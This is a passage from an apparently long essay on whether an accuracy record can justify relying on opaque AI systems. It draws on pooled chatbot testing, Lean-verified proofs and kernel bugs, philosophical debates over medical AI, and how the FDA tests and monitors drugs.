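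The chatbot's answers have no single prevalence of this kind, but the man should still ask how often it is wrong in cases like his. It might answer 98% of all tax questions correctly because most people ask easy ones. If he rents his home and runs two businesses from it, he may learn very little from that figure.

### Testing once for everyone

It would be wasteful for every user to do this work. If 100,000 people ask a chatbot about their taxes and each spends half an hour checking the answer, they use up 50,000 hours, and many of them will still miss the errors. Paying accountants $50 each to check 3,000 representative answers would cost $150,000, or $1.50 per user. The accountants would be better at it, and if they found no errors, everyone would know that the error rate was probably below 0.1%. No individual user would pay for such a test, so it has to come from the provider or from somebody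 acting for users in general. (Whether users can believe the resulting certificate is another matter.)

Pooled testing estimates how often the system is wrong, but it cannot show whether a particular user's answer is wrong. If 2% of the answers are wrong, 2,000 of the 100,000 taxpayers have a wrong answer, and the test results do not identify them. But testing can show which kinds of questions the system handles badly, so people with a lot at stake know when to pay for a check of their own case.

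There is also a danger in everyone relying on the pooled test. Ten thousand accountants will mostly make different mistakes, but one chatbot may give the same wrong answer to 10,000 people. If 1% of them check it and half of those spot the error, about 50 people will notice, and one report to the provider could be enough to fix it for everybody. If nobody checks, the error goes unnoticed until a tax inspector finds it. Each user's calculation leaves out this benefit to other people, so it can be rational for every individual to skip a check that the group needs somebody to do. (The group needs checkers who know different things, too, since 100 people with the same gap in their knowledge may all miss the same error.)

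In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated how people might stop checking an AI's answers. The simulated users could do a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify it, and they got accurate information about the AI's quality only when they verified. With a poor AI and hard tasks, a measure of over-reliance was about 0.30. It rose to about 0.51 when seeing others accept answers unchecked made users more inclined to do the same. Biswas built that tendency into the model, so the simulation doesn't show how strong it is in real life. But making verification visible to others reversed the effect, which suggests that letting people see when colleagues have checked something might help.

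Some checking therefore remains useful even when errors are rare. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a paper on AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, suggests that as error rates fall, the purpose of checking shifts from catching frequent errors toward keeping users' trust in line with the system's real performance.

### Outputs that a machine can check

A machine can check some outputs so easily and reliably that it hardly matters how often the system that produced them is wrong. Mathematical proof is the best example. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge instead released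 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer checks such a formal proof exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Putting a proof in this form used to be the laborious part. Hales reports that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

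Every Lean proof has to pass a small program called the kernel, no matter who or what wrote the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that within a day of Alpöge's release, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. A version of about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Rubinstein describes running that version through six kernels in about five hours, and all six accepted it. Readers don't need to trust Claude, Anthropic or Alpöge, because the proof that passed would be correct even if Claude had failed at nearly everything else it tried.

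Readers still rely on someone having stated the theorem correctly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But the Lean statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also looked at 290 mathematical results that OpenAI had published with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

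A formal proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The Lean check establishes the formal theorem, but a reader cannot assume that it also checked the written proof.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could substitute an easier theorem. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

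Readers also rely on the checker. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and that a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the report.

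Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who helped to build an older proof system, took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic, he says he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had missed. That is a fair complaint about the record up to July. But a search with a specialised AI then found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and according to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them. A second checker appears to offer real protection, as long as people keep it up to date.

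Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* how he created it after the kernel bugs were found. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under his supervision, and people then used con-leche to check Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis. This is less circular than it sounds, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof and the other checkers reached the same verdict on the Riemann hypothesis. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the guarantee still assumes the underlying set theory is consistent, and that bugs in the compiler or other supporting software could still undermine it. To guard against such bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language.

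Few automated decisions allow anything like this. Software can check the addition on the man's tax return, but no one has formally defined when a spare room counts as an office, and software has no way to observe how he uses it. For questions like that, he has to rely mostly on how the system has performed in other people's cases.

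## Can a record of accuracy justify trust in a system nobody can explain?

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone understood how it worked, relying on what had happened to other people who took it. The man with the tax return would be in much the same position if somebody had tested his chatbot properly. He would know how often it had been right for other people, but nobody could tell him why its answer to him was yes.

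Some philosophers think a good enough record of accuracy justifies relying on a system even when its own designers cannot explain its answers. Others think any record, however good, leaves out something important. Most of the debate is about medicine, where mistakes are serious and drugs are a natural comparison.

### Why London prefers testing to explanation

The philosopher Alex John London wrote the best-known defence of unexplained systems in 2019. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote his conclusion that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". (They disagree with him, for reasons that come later.)

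London starts with why people want explanations. We expect experts to justify what they recommend, and in some fields they do it very well. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will carry a certain load, because she has good mathematical models of the forces involved and can work out what would happen if the design changed. Designers give a deep learning system no such model. They train it on many examples, such as photographs of retinas labelled with the right diagnosis, and it picks up patterns that go with each diagnosis. Those patterns may have little to do with what causes the disease, which makes the system look rather suspect compared with the engineer.

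London replies that medicine was never much like bridge-building. He gives aspirin and lithium as examples of drugs that doctors used without knowing why they worked. Psychiatrists had used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and when he wrote, the reason it worked was still uncertain. Doctors' judgement can also be hard to explain. A doctor often has to decide whether a trial's result applies to someone older or sicker than the people in the trial, and she may not be able to say exactly how she reaches her decision. Another doctor with the same training might decide differently.

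Medical explanations are also often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Any patient could have understood this explanation, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false, after a great many women had had a more damaging operation than they needed. Another plausible but mistaken theory led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. London concludes that a careful test of whether a treatment works is better evidence than a convincing account of why it should.

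If a record of accuracy can justify trust in an opaque system, insisting on explanations can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme have cancer. An opaque system would find 900 of them, and an explainable one would find 850 with the same number of false alarms. Anyone who chooses the explainable system needs to say what makes up for missing 50 more cancers.

London's view is less sweeping than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has been tested, much as they approve a drug for particular uses. He thinks developers should try the system on several datasets, then compare it with current practice in trials that measure patient outcomes, and that somebody should keep auditing it once it is in use. He does not consider a high test score enough, and very few benchmark scores are backed by anything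 like this testing and auditing.

Aspirin and lithium show that people can have good evidence that something works without knowing why, but explanations are still useful. An engineer can use theory to predict what her bridge would do in a stronger wind than it has ever faced, whereas a record covers only the conditions in which somebody collected it. This difference matters in the case that London and his opponents argue about most.

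### The asthma patients

A research team led by Rich Caruana studied systems that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the data had a below-average death rate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read, because they could correct the weight it gave to asthma.

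Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 15% would die without it. A predicted risk of 5% is correct as long as hospitals keep giving them intensive care. If a hospital sent these patients home because of the prediction, three times as many of them would die.

London thinks this example supports his view. The network correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, and a hospital could use that to find patients who need more than the usual care. Nobody had tested whether it could predict who would do badly without treatment, so nobody should have used it for that. He adds that every patient's chance of dying reflects the care they received, so the same problem could affect patients with other conditions. Correcting the figure for asthma by hand would not fix those other errors.

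I think that he is right about the mistake, but the example also shows what explanations are good for. -- 

Testing the network on more past records would not have exposed the danger, because the patients with asthma in those records had also been in intensive care. A hospital trial would have exposed it, but perhaps only after several people had died. Someone who could see the asthma pattern and knew how hospitals treat asthma could have warned of the danger without risk to anyone. With that explanation, people would have known what to test, although it would not have proved the system safe or unsafe.

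### Computational reliabilism

London's argument is mostly about which systems hospitals should use. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) gives a more general theory of when a person is justified in believing a system's output, which he calls computational reliabilism. It borrows from a theory associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs. For example, someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing that there is a cup on the table, even if they know nothing about optics.

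On Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. It must tend to be right across a suitable range of cases, which requires more than having been right so far.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) explain why they base the justification for trust on reliability rather than transparency. Suppose a second program explains a skin cancer classifier by pointing to a mole's size, shape and colour. The doctor now needs a reason to think the second program describes the classifier correctly. A third program would raise the same question. Eventually she has to rely on something she has not looked inside, so she might as well ask directly whether the classifier is reliable.

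To answer that, Durán looks for three types of evidence, which he calls reliability indicators:

- **Technical performance** covers how the developers collected their data, how the system did on cases with known answers, and whether similar methods have worked before. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses, did badly here. Its makers had tested it poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to stop a software fault from hurting someone.
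- **Scientific practice** covers whether people with the right expertise helped to build the system, and whether it fits with what is already known about the subject.
- **Social assessment** covers whether other people have examined the outputs, tried to replicate them and argued about them.

Durán (2025), in an earlier version of the chapter, gives an example of social assessment. Researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Other scientists warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses, an especially serious risk for people with already weak immune systems. The researchers largely accepted the warning, but research on the drug continued, and further laboratory tests supported their original belief that it might help. The system's output was a reason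 to investigate baricitinib, and the argument that followed helped to establish who should avoid it.

The same chapter warns that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to what local doctors thought best. (The mismatch doesn't prove that the local doctors were right, but it was a good reason not to assume that the American record would carry over.)

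### A face classifier with an impressive score

Durán's main example of why accuracy is not enough is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people with no convictions and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police.

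The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the area under the curve. This means that if someone picked one photograph at random from each group, the network would give the criminal's photograph the higher score about 95% of the time. Durán takes the score, less precisely, to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, but the result is impressive on either reading. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what a coin toss would give. So there was some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

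Durán calls this sort of work "just a bunch of data analysis". He argues that this network's output could not justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal, however accurate the network was. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's designers built in nothing about either.

His verdict seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with his own definition. He calls a system reliable when its outputs are true most of the time, so a network that really did classify 95% of new faces correctly would be reliable, and its outputs would be justified. It makes more sense to say that the test gave very little reason to expect this accuracy anywhere else. The two sets of photographs may have differed in ways unrelated to face shape. Wu and Zhang tried to allow for lighting, camera angle and clothing, but they could only allow for differences they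 had thought of. Also, about four in ten of their photographs showed criminals. In a crowd where one person in 100 is a criminal, most of the people the network picked out would not be criminals, for the same reason that most of the bank's fraud warnings were false.

Background knowledge helps us judge how suspicious to be of a good score. There is no well-established reason why the curve of someone's mouth should reveal whether they have broken the law, so a good score on that task is much more likely to come from a flaw in the test than from a discovery. On this view, scientific practice and social assessment provide evidence about whether a system's accuracy is real and will last, rather than adding requirements after its accuracy has been proved. This also suggests a small correction to London. A plausible theory can't replace a test, but an implausible result should have to pass more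 tests than a plausible one.

### What the theory leaves open

Durán's definition has a strange consequence for end-users. Suppose two people get the same correct answer from the same well-tested chatbot. One chose it after reading about the tests, and the other used the first chatbot he found. Under the definition, both are equally justified in believing the answer because the chatbot is reliable, even though the second person would have believed a terrible chatbot just as readily. People deciding what to do need evidence of reliability that they can obtain, and someone filling in a tax return has no access to most of Durán's indicators.

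The theory is also less helpful than it sounds when a doctor and a system disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that which one is more reliable, and therefore which one to follow, can depend on how broadly one compares them. For example, a system might be better than a doctor at judging pneumonia patients in general but worse at judging those with asthma. Durán admits that he has no full account of which indicators should count for more when they conflict.

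Some serious errors are also too rare to affect an accuracy figure much. The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised this problem, and Durán has since proposed further conditions meant to prevent such errors. Under the earlier cost model, a system that is right 99.9% of the time may still need checking if the other 0.1% of its outputs would kill someone.

### From believing an output to acting on it

A doctor who is justified in believing a system's prediction still has to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups accept the prediction, and both could say they are putting safety first.

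In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues take this point further than Durán and Jongsma do. They worry that an opaque system can hide value judgements inside what looks like a factual output. A recommendation of chemotherapy, for example, may rest on an implicit assumption that a few more months of life are worth a lot of pain. The patient might disagree, but neither she nor her doctor can find out what assumptions the recommendation rests on.

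Durán and Jongsma reply that the trouble comes from giving the patient only one option, not from opacity. A system could rank several treatments and list the risks of each, and the patient could then choose. This works well if the provider can say what the ranking measures. A patient who knows it measures expected survival can give it less weight if she cares more about comfort. It works less well if the developers trained the system to imitate doctors' past decisions, because then perhaps nobody knows which values went into the ranking.

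It would often be better to ask such a system for predictions that researchers can check against what happened to other patients, such as "About 60% of patients like you are alive after five years, and a third have lasting nerve damage." A record of accuracy can't show whether the treatment is worth it, which is for the patient to decide.

Véliz and colleagues also point out that a system can stop being reliable without anyone noticing. They imagine a factory whose pollution causes severe cancers nearby. An algorithm learns, correctly, that when a scan is unclear, patients from that area are more likely to have a serious cancer. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm goes on overestimating how serious these patients' cancers are, and some of them have operations they don't need. The mistake is hard to spot because each unnecessary operation looks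 like a success, since the surgeon removed a tumour and the patient is alive.

They argue that Durán and Jongsma's indicators would miss this sort of overtreatment and that only randomised trials would reveal it. But a trial that ended before the factory closed would have missed it too. A record of accuracy therefore needs to show when its results were collected, and somebody has to keep adding new ones.

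Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, say that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the data that went into it were good. This is sensible advice, but it requires some assessment of the output, and the theory seemed to offer a way to rely on an output without assessing it. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan also suggests that doctors will often miss unreasonable outputs.

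### Do doctors owe their patients reasons?

Some critics think London and Durán leave out what a doctor owes the patient. These critics believe good care has to be effective and respect the patient's dignity and autonomy, and that doctors can't provide it if they can't explain a diagnosis or a treatment. A patient told she has a serious illness may refuse to believe it until someone explains how the doctor knows. She may also give up on a treatment with unpleasant side effects if the only reason anyone can offer is that a computer chose it.

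These critics would still let doctors use opaque systems in two situations. The first is when the system points out something the doctor missed and she can then see for herself that it is right, as a writer does with a spellchecker. The second is when a patient's condition is so desperate that there is little to lose.

Critics of opaque AI systems have a good answer to the comparison with lithium. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works, but she knows why she is prescribing it. Her patient has unstable moods, the trials included people of a similar age, and she can look up how many of them got better. When an opaque system recommends a treatment, she doesn't know which facts about her patient led to the recommendation.

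This is an important difference, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. If researchers had run a proper trial of the system, the doctor could say, "Patients like you did better when their doctors followed this system's advice." She gives the same kind of reason for lithium. It would probably satisfy a patient who mainly wants to know whether the advice is any good.

A record of accuracy would not help a patient whose medical file contains a mistake. If the system recommended against surgery because her file wrongly lists a heart condition, she needs to know that the condition affected the recommendation. She can't learn this from the system's average accuracy, and she may be the only person who would spot the error.

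Requiring doctors to confirm every output themselves could also harm patients, because a system is most valuable when it detects something doctors can't. The harm may not be very great in diagnosis, where a doctor who can't see the cancer that a system has flagged on a scan can order a biopsy, which checks the output without explaining it. But there is often no such test for predictions about which treatment will work best in the long run, and a doctor who ignored every recommendation she couldn't confirm might get worse results for her patients than one who followed a well-tested system.

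### Accuracy in the hands of doctors

Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could do a lot of good in medicine, but they argue that London is too quick to assume that an accurate system will make patients healthier. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it, and doctors may ignore a system they don't understand. Psychologists have found that people sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find the algorithm opaque.

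A made-up example shows how this could reverse London's conclusion. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time. An opaque system is right 95% of the time, but they follow it in only half their cases. An explainable system is right 90% of the time, and they follow it in nine cases out of ten. If they choose which cases to follow at random, they will be right 87.5% of the time with the opaque system and 89% with the explainable one, even though the explainable system is less accurate.

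However, doctors do not ignore advice at random, and explanations can make people follow bad advice as well as good, as they did with laypeople in the skin cancer experiments. So it is hard to predict which system would help patients more. Hospitals would have to try both, as London recommends in calling for trials that measure patients' health. London disagrees with Hatherley and colleagues less than it seems, since both sides would have to accept the result of a trial in which doctors used the system with their patients.

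Hatherley and colleagues also question whether hospitals have to choose between accuracy and explanation. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the trade-off a myth. She argues that simple models often do as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure, and that people can improve a model more easily when they can see how it works. If an explainable system is just as accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque one. But this doesn't help the man with the tax return much, because no simple model comes close to a modern chatbot at answering questions in ordinary language.

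The public may be more relaxed about opacity in medicine than philosophers are. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study of citizens' juries, small groups of the public who discuss a question at length. Jurors were less likely to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other areas. This fits the difference between the patient and OQ. A patient mostly wants to get better, while someone turned down by a bank wants to know why.

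### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard has a different worry, which would apply even if everyone used these systems well. He accepts that generative AI is reliable, in the sense that its answers are very likely to be right, but he objects that it is not safe. He calls an outcome safe if it could not easily have failed to happen. Someone hanging off the side of a penthouse by their hands may survive, but they could easily have fallen, unlike someone watching television inside. A correct answer has epistemic safety if it could not easily have been wrong.

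He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is reliable, but he thinks nobody should trust it. Real parachutes come with a second chute, so a skydiver whose first one fails is very unlikely to be left without one.

Pritchard thinks that knowledge requires safety too, meaning that you couldn't easily have been wrong. If you hold a ticket for a national lottery, the odds alone make it almost certain that you have lost, but you don't know that you have, because only a few balls would have had to fall differently for you to win. Once you read the result in a respected newspaper, you do know.

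Pritchard argues that generative AI resembles the parachute. It usually gives true answers because its training makes it imitate what knowledgeable people say. But it sometimes invents facts, or even sources, and usually retracts them as soon as the user objects. Pritchard borrows the term "epistemic indifference" for this. He thinks that a chatbot is not concerned with truth at all, unlike an expert who makes a mistake while trying to get it right, or a liar who knows that what she says is false. Its true answers could therefore easily have been false.

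The last step doesn't follow, because a thermometer is indifferent to truth and its readings can still be very safe in Pritchard's sense. Safety depends on how easily the answer could have been different, and that can vary a lot between systems with the same accuracy. For example, two chatbots might each be right 98% of the time. The first always answers the same 98% of questions correctly and always gets the other 2% wrong. The second has a 2% chance of getting any question wrong each time someone asks it. Most of the first chatbot's answers are safe, and arguably none of the second's are.

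A user could ask the second chatbot three times and take the majority answer, which would reduce the error rate from 2% to about 0.1% if the errors were independent, but asking the first chatbot again would not help. Real chatbots probably fall in between, with common questions safer than obscure ones. Testers can measure this to some extent by asking the same question in many slightly different ways. An answer that changes with the wording is unreliable, even if the user happened to get the right one.

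### Does a lack of safety rule out reliance?

Pritchard believes that it is appropriate to rely on something only if the outcome is safe, which seems too strong. A person in a burning plane should use a parachute that works 99% of the time if it is the only one on board, but a skydiver on holiday should not, because she can wait for a better one. The parachute is equally unsafe in both cases, so whether to rely on it must depend on the alternatives and on what there is to lose.

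The lottery example has a similar explanation. Pritchard is right that you would be appalled if someone tore up your ticket just because it had probably lost. But checking the result takes a minute and the prize is enormous, so throwing the ticket away unchecked is foolish whatever we think about knowledge.

The parachute example is still partly right, because close calls are a sign that a record may not hold in new conditions. If the chance of failure really is 1% on every jump, close calls on the other 99 make no difference to the skydiver, but in practice nobody can be sure of the 1%. A parachute that only just opened on 99 jumps might fail on most jumps with a heavier jumper or in damp weather, and a well-made one probably wouldn't. The asthma predictions were fragile in much the same way, because they were correct only while hospitals kept sending those patients to intensive care.

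So a lack of safety may prevent someone from knowing that an answer is right, and it is a good reason to be cautious about a record of accuracy, but it doesn't make acting on the answer irrational. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for its answers. If the man with the tax return finds the rule in the official guidance and sees that it covers him, he knows he can claim the deduction, even though he first heard about it from a chatbot.

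His example of the careless tax adviser also shows that safety can come from outside the adviser. The boss who audits the adviser's work serves much the same purpose as the second parachute. An AI provider could similarly have another system or a person check answers before they reach the user. Testing the chatbot once before release would not be a substitute, because it would not catch later failures.

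### Would an approved medicine pass?

Many medicines would fail Pritchard's test if we asked whether they would work for a particular patient. The woman with high blood pressure takes a tablet that helps some people and not others. Even if it helps her, she could easily have been one of the people it doesn't help. If it were wrong to rely on anything that fails the test, she would be wrong to take the tablet, which can't be right.

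Pritchard could reply that she is relying on a weaker claim than that the tablet will work. The claim might be that it helps a fair proportion of people like her and seldom does serious harm. If large and careful trials support this claim, it could not easily be false, and she can know it without knowing whether the tablet will help her. Similarly, someone with a lottery ticket can know the odds without knowing whether the ticket has lost.

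That seems a good way to think about the tablet, but it works equally well for the chatbot. If accountants have checked thousands of its answers to questions like his, the man can know that about 98% of such answers are right. He then knows how much confidence to put in his own answer, even though it could be wrong.

The patient can ask her doctor how often the tablet works, and nobody tells her that it certainly will. The man who asked the chatbot whether he could deduct the cost received only a yes and a figure, so he probably doesn't think of the answer as having a 98% chance of being right. If he treats it as a fact, he has no reason to keep his receipts or to ask an accountant about the larger items.

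### What a good record is enough for

How much trust a record of accuracy can justify depends a great deal on its details. "Right about 95% of the photographs in our collection" justifies hardly anything except more testing. "Right about 98% of 3,000 recent questions from self-employed people, as marked by accountants" is much more useful, because readers can tell whose questions were tested, how many there were and who decided what counted as correct. Adding the date of the test and the accuracy of whatever people would otherwise have used would make it better still.

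A record of the second kind is enough for the man to claim an ordinary deduction, without anyone explaining the chatbot to him, when a mistake would cost him $1,000 that he could afford to pay back. If his circumstances are unusual or he could lose his business, the record is not enough and he should pay an accountant. It is also not enough for a journalist who wants to report the answer as a fact, because her readers will assume she knows it is true.

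A doctor can reasonably order a biopsy on the recommendation of a system that is accurate on patients like hers, since the biopsy will show whether the system was right. Before she removes a breast or starts chemotherapy based on the system alone, she should want a trial showing that patients do better when doctors follow its recommendations, and she also needs to ask what the patient wants.

No accuracy figure would have been enough for OQ, because even if SCHUFA's scores were right 98% of the time, hers could have been among the 2% that were wrong. To find out, she needed to see which facts the score used. If any were wrong, she needed someone at the bank or at SCHUFA to correct them.

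## What are patients relying on when they take a regulated medicine?

The woman with high blood pressure relies on checks that other people made, mostly before her doctor had heard of the drug. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, and regulators in other rich countries work similarly.

A company can't sell a new drug until it has shown the FDA that the drug is safe and that it works. Nobody else has to prove that the drug is dangerous or useless to keep it off the market. "Safe" means that the benefits outweigh the harms for people who need the drug, so the FDA accepts side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that the FDA's power comes from controlling entry to the market. A rich company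 can treat a fine as a business expense, but it can't sell a drug that the FDA refuses to approve.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company with a new compound that relaxes blood vessels first tests it on cells and animals, which should rule out anything obviously poisonous. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, a review of early drug testing, describes the three phases of human trials that follow. In Phase I, a few people, usually healthy volunteers, take increasing doses while researchers watch for harm. In Phase II, researchers give the drug to a small group of patients, look for signs that it works, and settle on a dose. Phase III tests that dose on many more patients.

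If 1,000 patients took the new drug and their blood pressure fell by ten points, that would prove very little, because people often join a trial when their readings are unusually high, and many would have improved anyway. So researchers assign people at random to the drug or a dummy tablet, preferably without telling patients or doctors who is getting which. If blood pressure falls by ten points in the drug group and four in the other, the drug probably accounts for about six. Randomisation tends to balance the groups even on differences nobody has thought of. Wu and Zhang could not balance their photographs of criminals in this way. An independent committee often reviews the results as they come in and can stop the trial if the drug seems to be hurting people.

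A trial can still give the wrong answer by luck. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about one chance in 40 of appearing to work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 200 really work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. After one trial each, 180 working drugs and 20 useless ones would pass, so a tenth of the successful drugs would be useless. If every drug had to pass two trials, 162 working drugs would get through, along with perhaps one useless one. (The second trial has a cost, because 38 good drugs would now fail instead of 20.)

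The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. The law has long allowed the agency to accept one trial with supporting evidence, and its faster routes to approval often involve fewer and shorter trials.

FDA staff then review the company's data. If they approve the drug, it is for particular uses, and the label sets out the dose, the known risks and who should avoid it. For example, the labels of many blood pressure drugs warn against taking them during pregnancy. American doctors may prescribe a drug for other purposes, but a patient who takes it for one of those is relying on less evidence.

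A trial tests only the tablets made for it, but a patient may take one from a batch made years later. The factory therefore has to follow set procedures, test its batches and keep records that inspectors can examine. These controls failed with valsartan, a common blood pressure drug, when a Chinese manufacturer switched to a new process that produced small amounts of a chemical that probably causes cancer. Patients and doctors had no way to notice, because the tablets still lowered blood pressure. Chemical tests detected the contaminant in 2018, some years after the change, and companies in many countries recalled their tablets.

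The woman's doctor and pharmacist know things about her that the FDA doesn't. Her doctor can see that she has weak kidneys, and her pharmacist may notice that another doctor has prescribed a drug that interacts badly with the new tablet. AI Now describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence, since they can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug that the FDA should have examined more carefully.

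### Harms that appear later

The Hospitalist reports that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If 500 people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, then by the rule of three it could still affect about one person in 167, or 6,000 in a million patients. A six-month trial also can't reveal a harm that takes five years to develop.

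Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the FDA, and companies have to pass on the reports they receive. This works best when the harm is unusual. In *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*, Schwartz and Woloshin give the example of Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis. The company withdrew it after two cases of PML, a brain infection so rare that two cases were enough to cause concern. Tysabri returned to the market once researchers had worked out which patients were most at risk, but new cases then appeared among patients they had thought were at low risk.

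Side-effect reports are much less useful when a drug causes a problem that is already common. The arthritis painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but many older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the drug. Its manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after seeing the extra heart attacks in a long randomised trial it had set up to test whether the drug prevented bowel polyps.

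Such a trial may come very late. Doctors used epoetin to treat anaemia in cancer patients. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* notes that 13 years passed between the drug's approval and the report of a breast cancer trial that linked it to deaths and tumour growth. An independent safety committee had spotted the danger and stopped the trial.

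### Most drugs fail

Few drugs reach a pharmacy. The pass rates for 2014 to 2023 in Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* imply that, of every 1,000 drugs that enter Phase I, about 470 pass it, 132 also pass Phase II, 72 pass Phase III and 67 reach the market. This 6.7% success rate compares with 10.4% in a well-known 2014 analysis cited by Chancellor (2024). The decline seems to have stopped more recently, since IQVIA (2026), a health data company, found that success rates were holding steady.

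These figures treat each use of a drug as a separate attempt, so a drug that fails against one disease may still succeed against another. Companies also abandon some drugs to save money. Even so, more than half of the failures in Phases II and III happen because the drug doesn't work well enough.

The high failure rate among these drugs shows that a plausible theory alone is weak evidence that a drug works. Every one of them had a theory behind it, and usually encouraging results in animals. The people who believed in these theories knew a lot about the disease and had a lot of money at stake, and they were wrong about most of their drugs. The failure rate doesn't prove that the tests are good, since tossing a coin would also reject half the drugs at each stage.

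Better chemistry has not solved this problem. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, describes an analysis of about 60 drugs from companies that use AI for drug discovery. The drugs passed Phase I 80–90% of the time, far above average, but passed Phase II only about 40% of the time, close to the historical rate. According to the review, the rates differ because Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing well-behaved molecules, whereas Phase II tests whether the theory of the disease is right. The sample is small, but the explanation fits the general pattern that a larger share of drugs fails in Phase II than in any other stage.

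### How the rules arose

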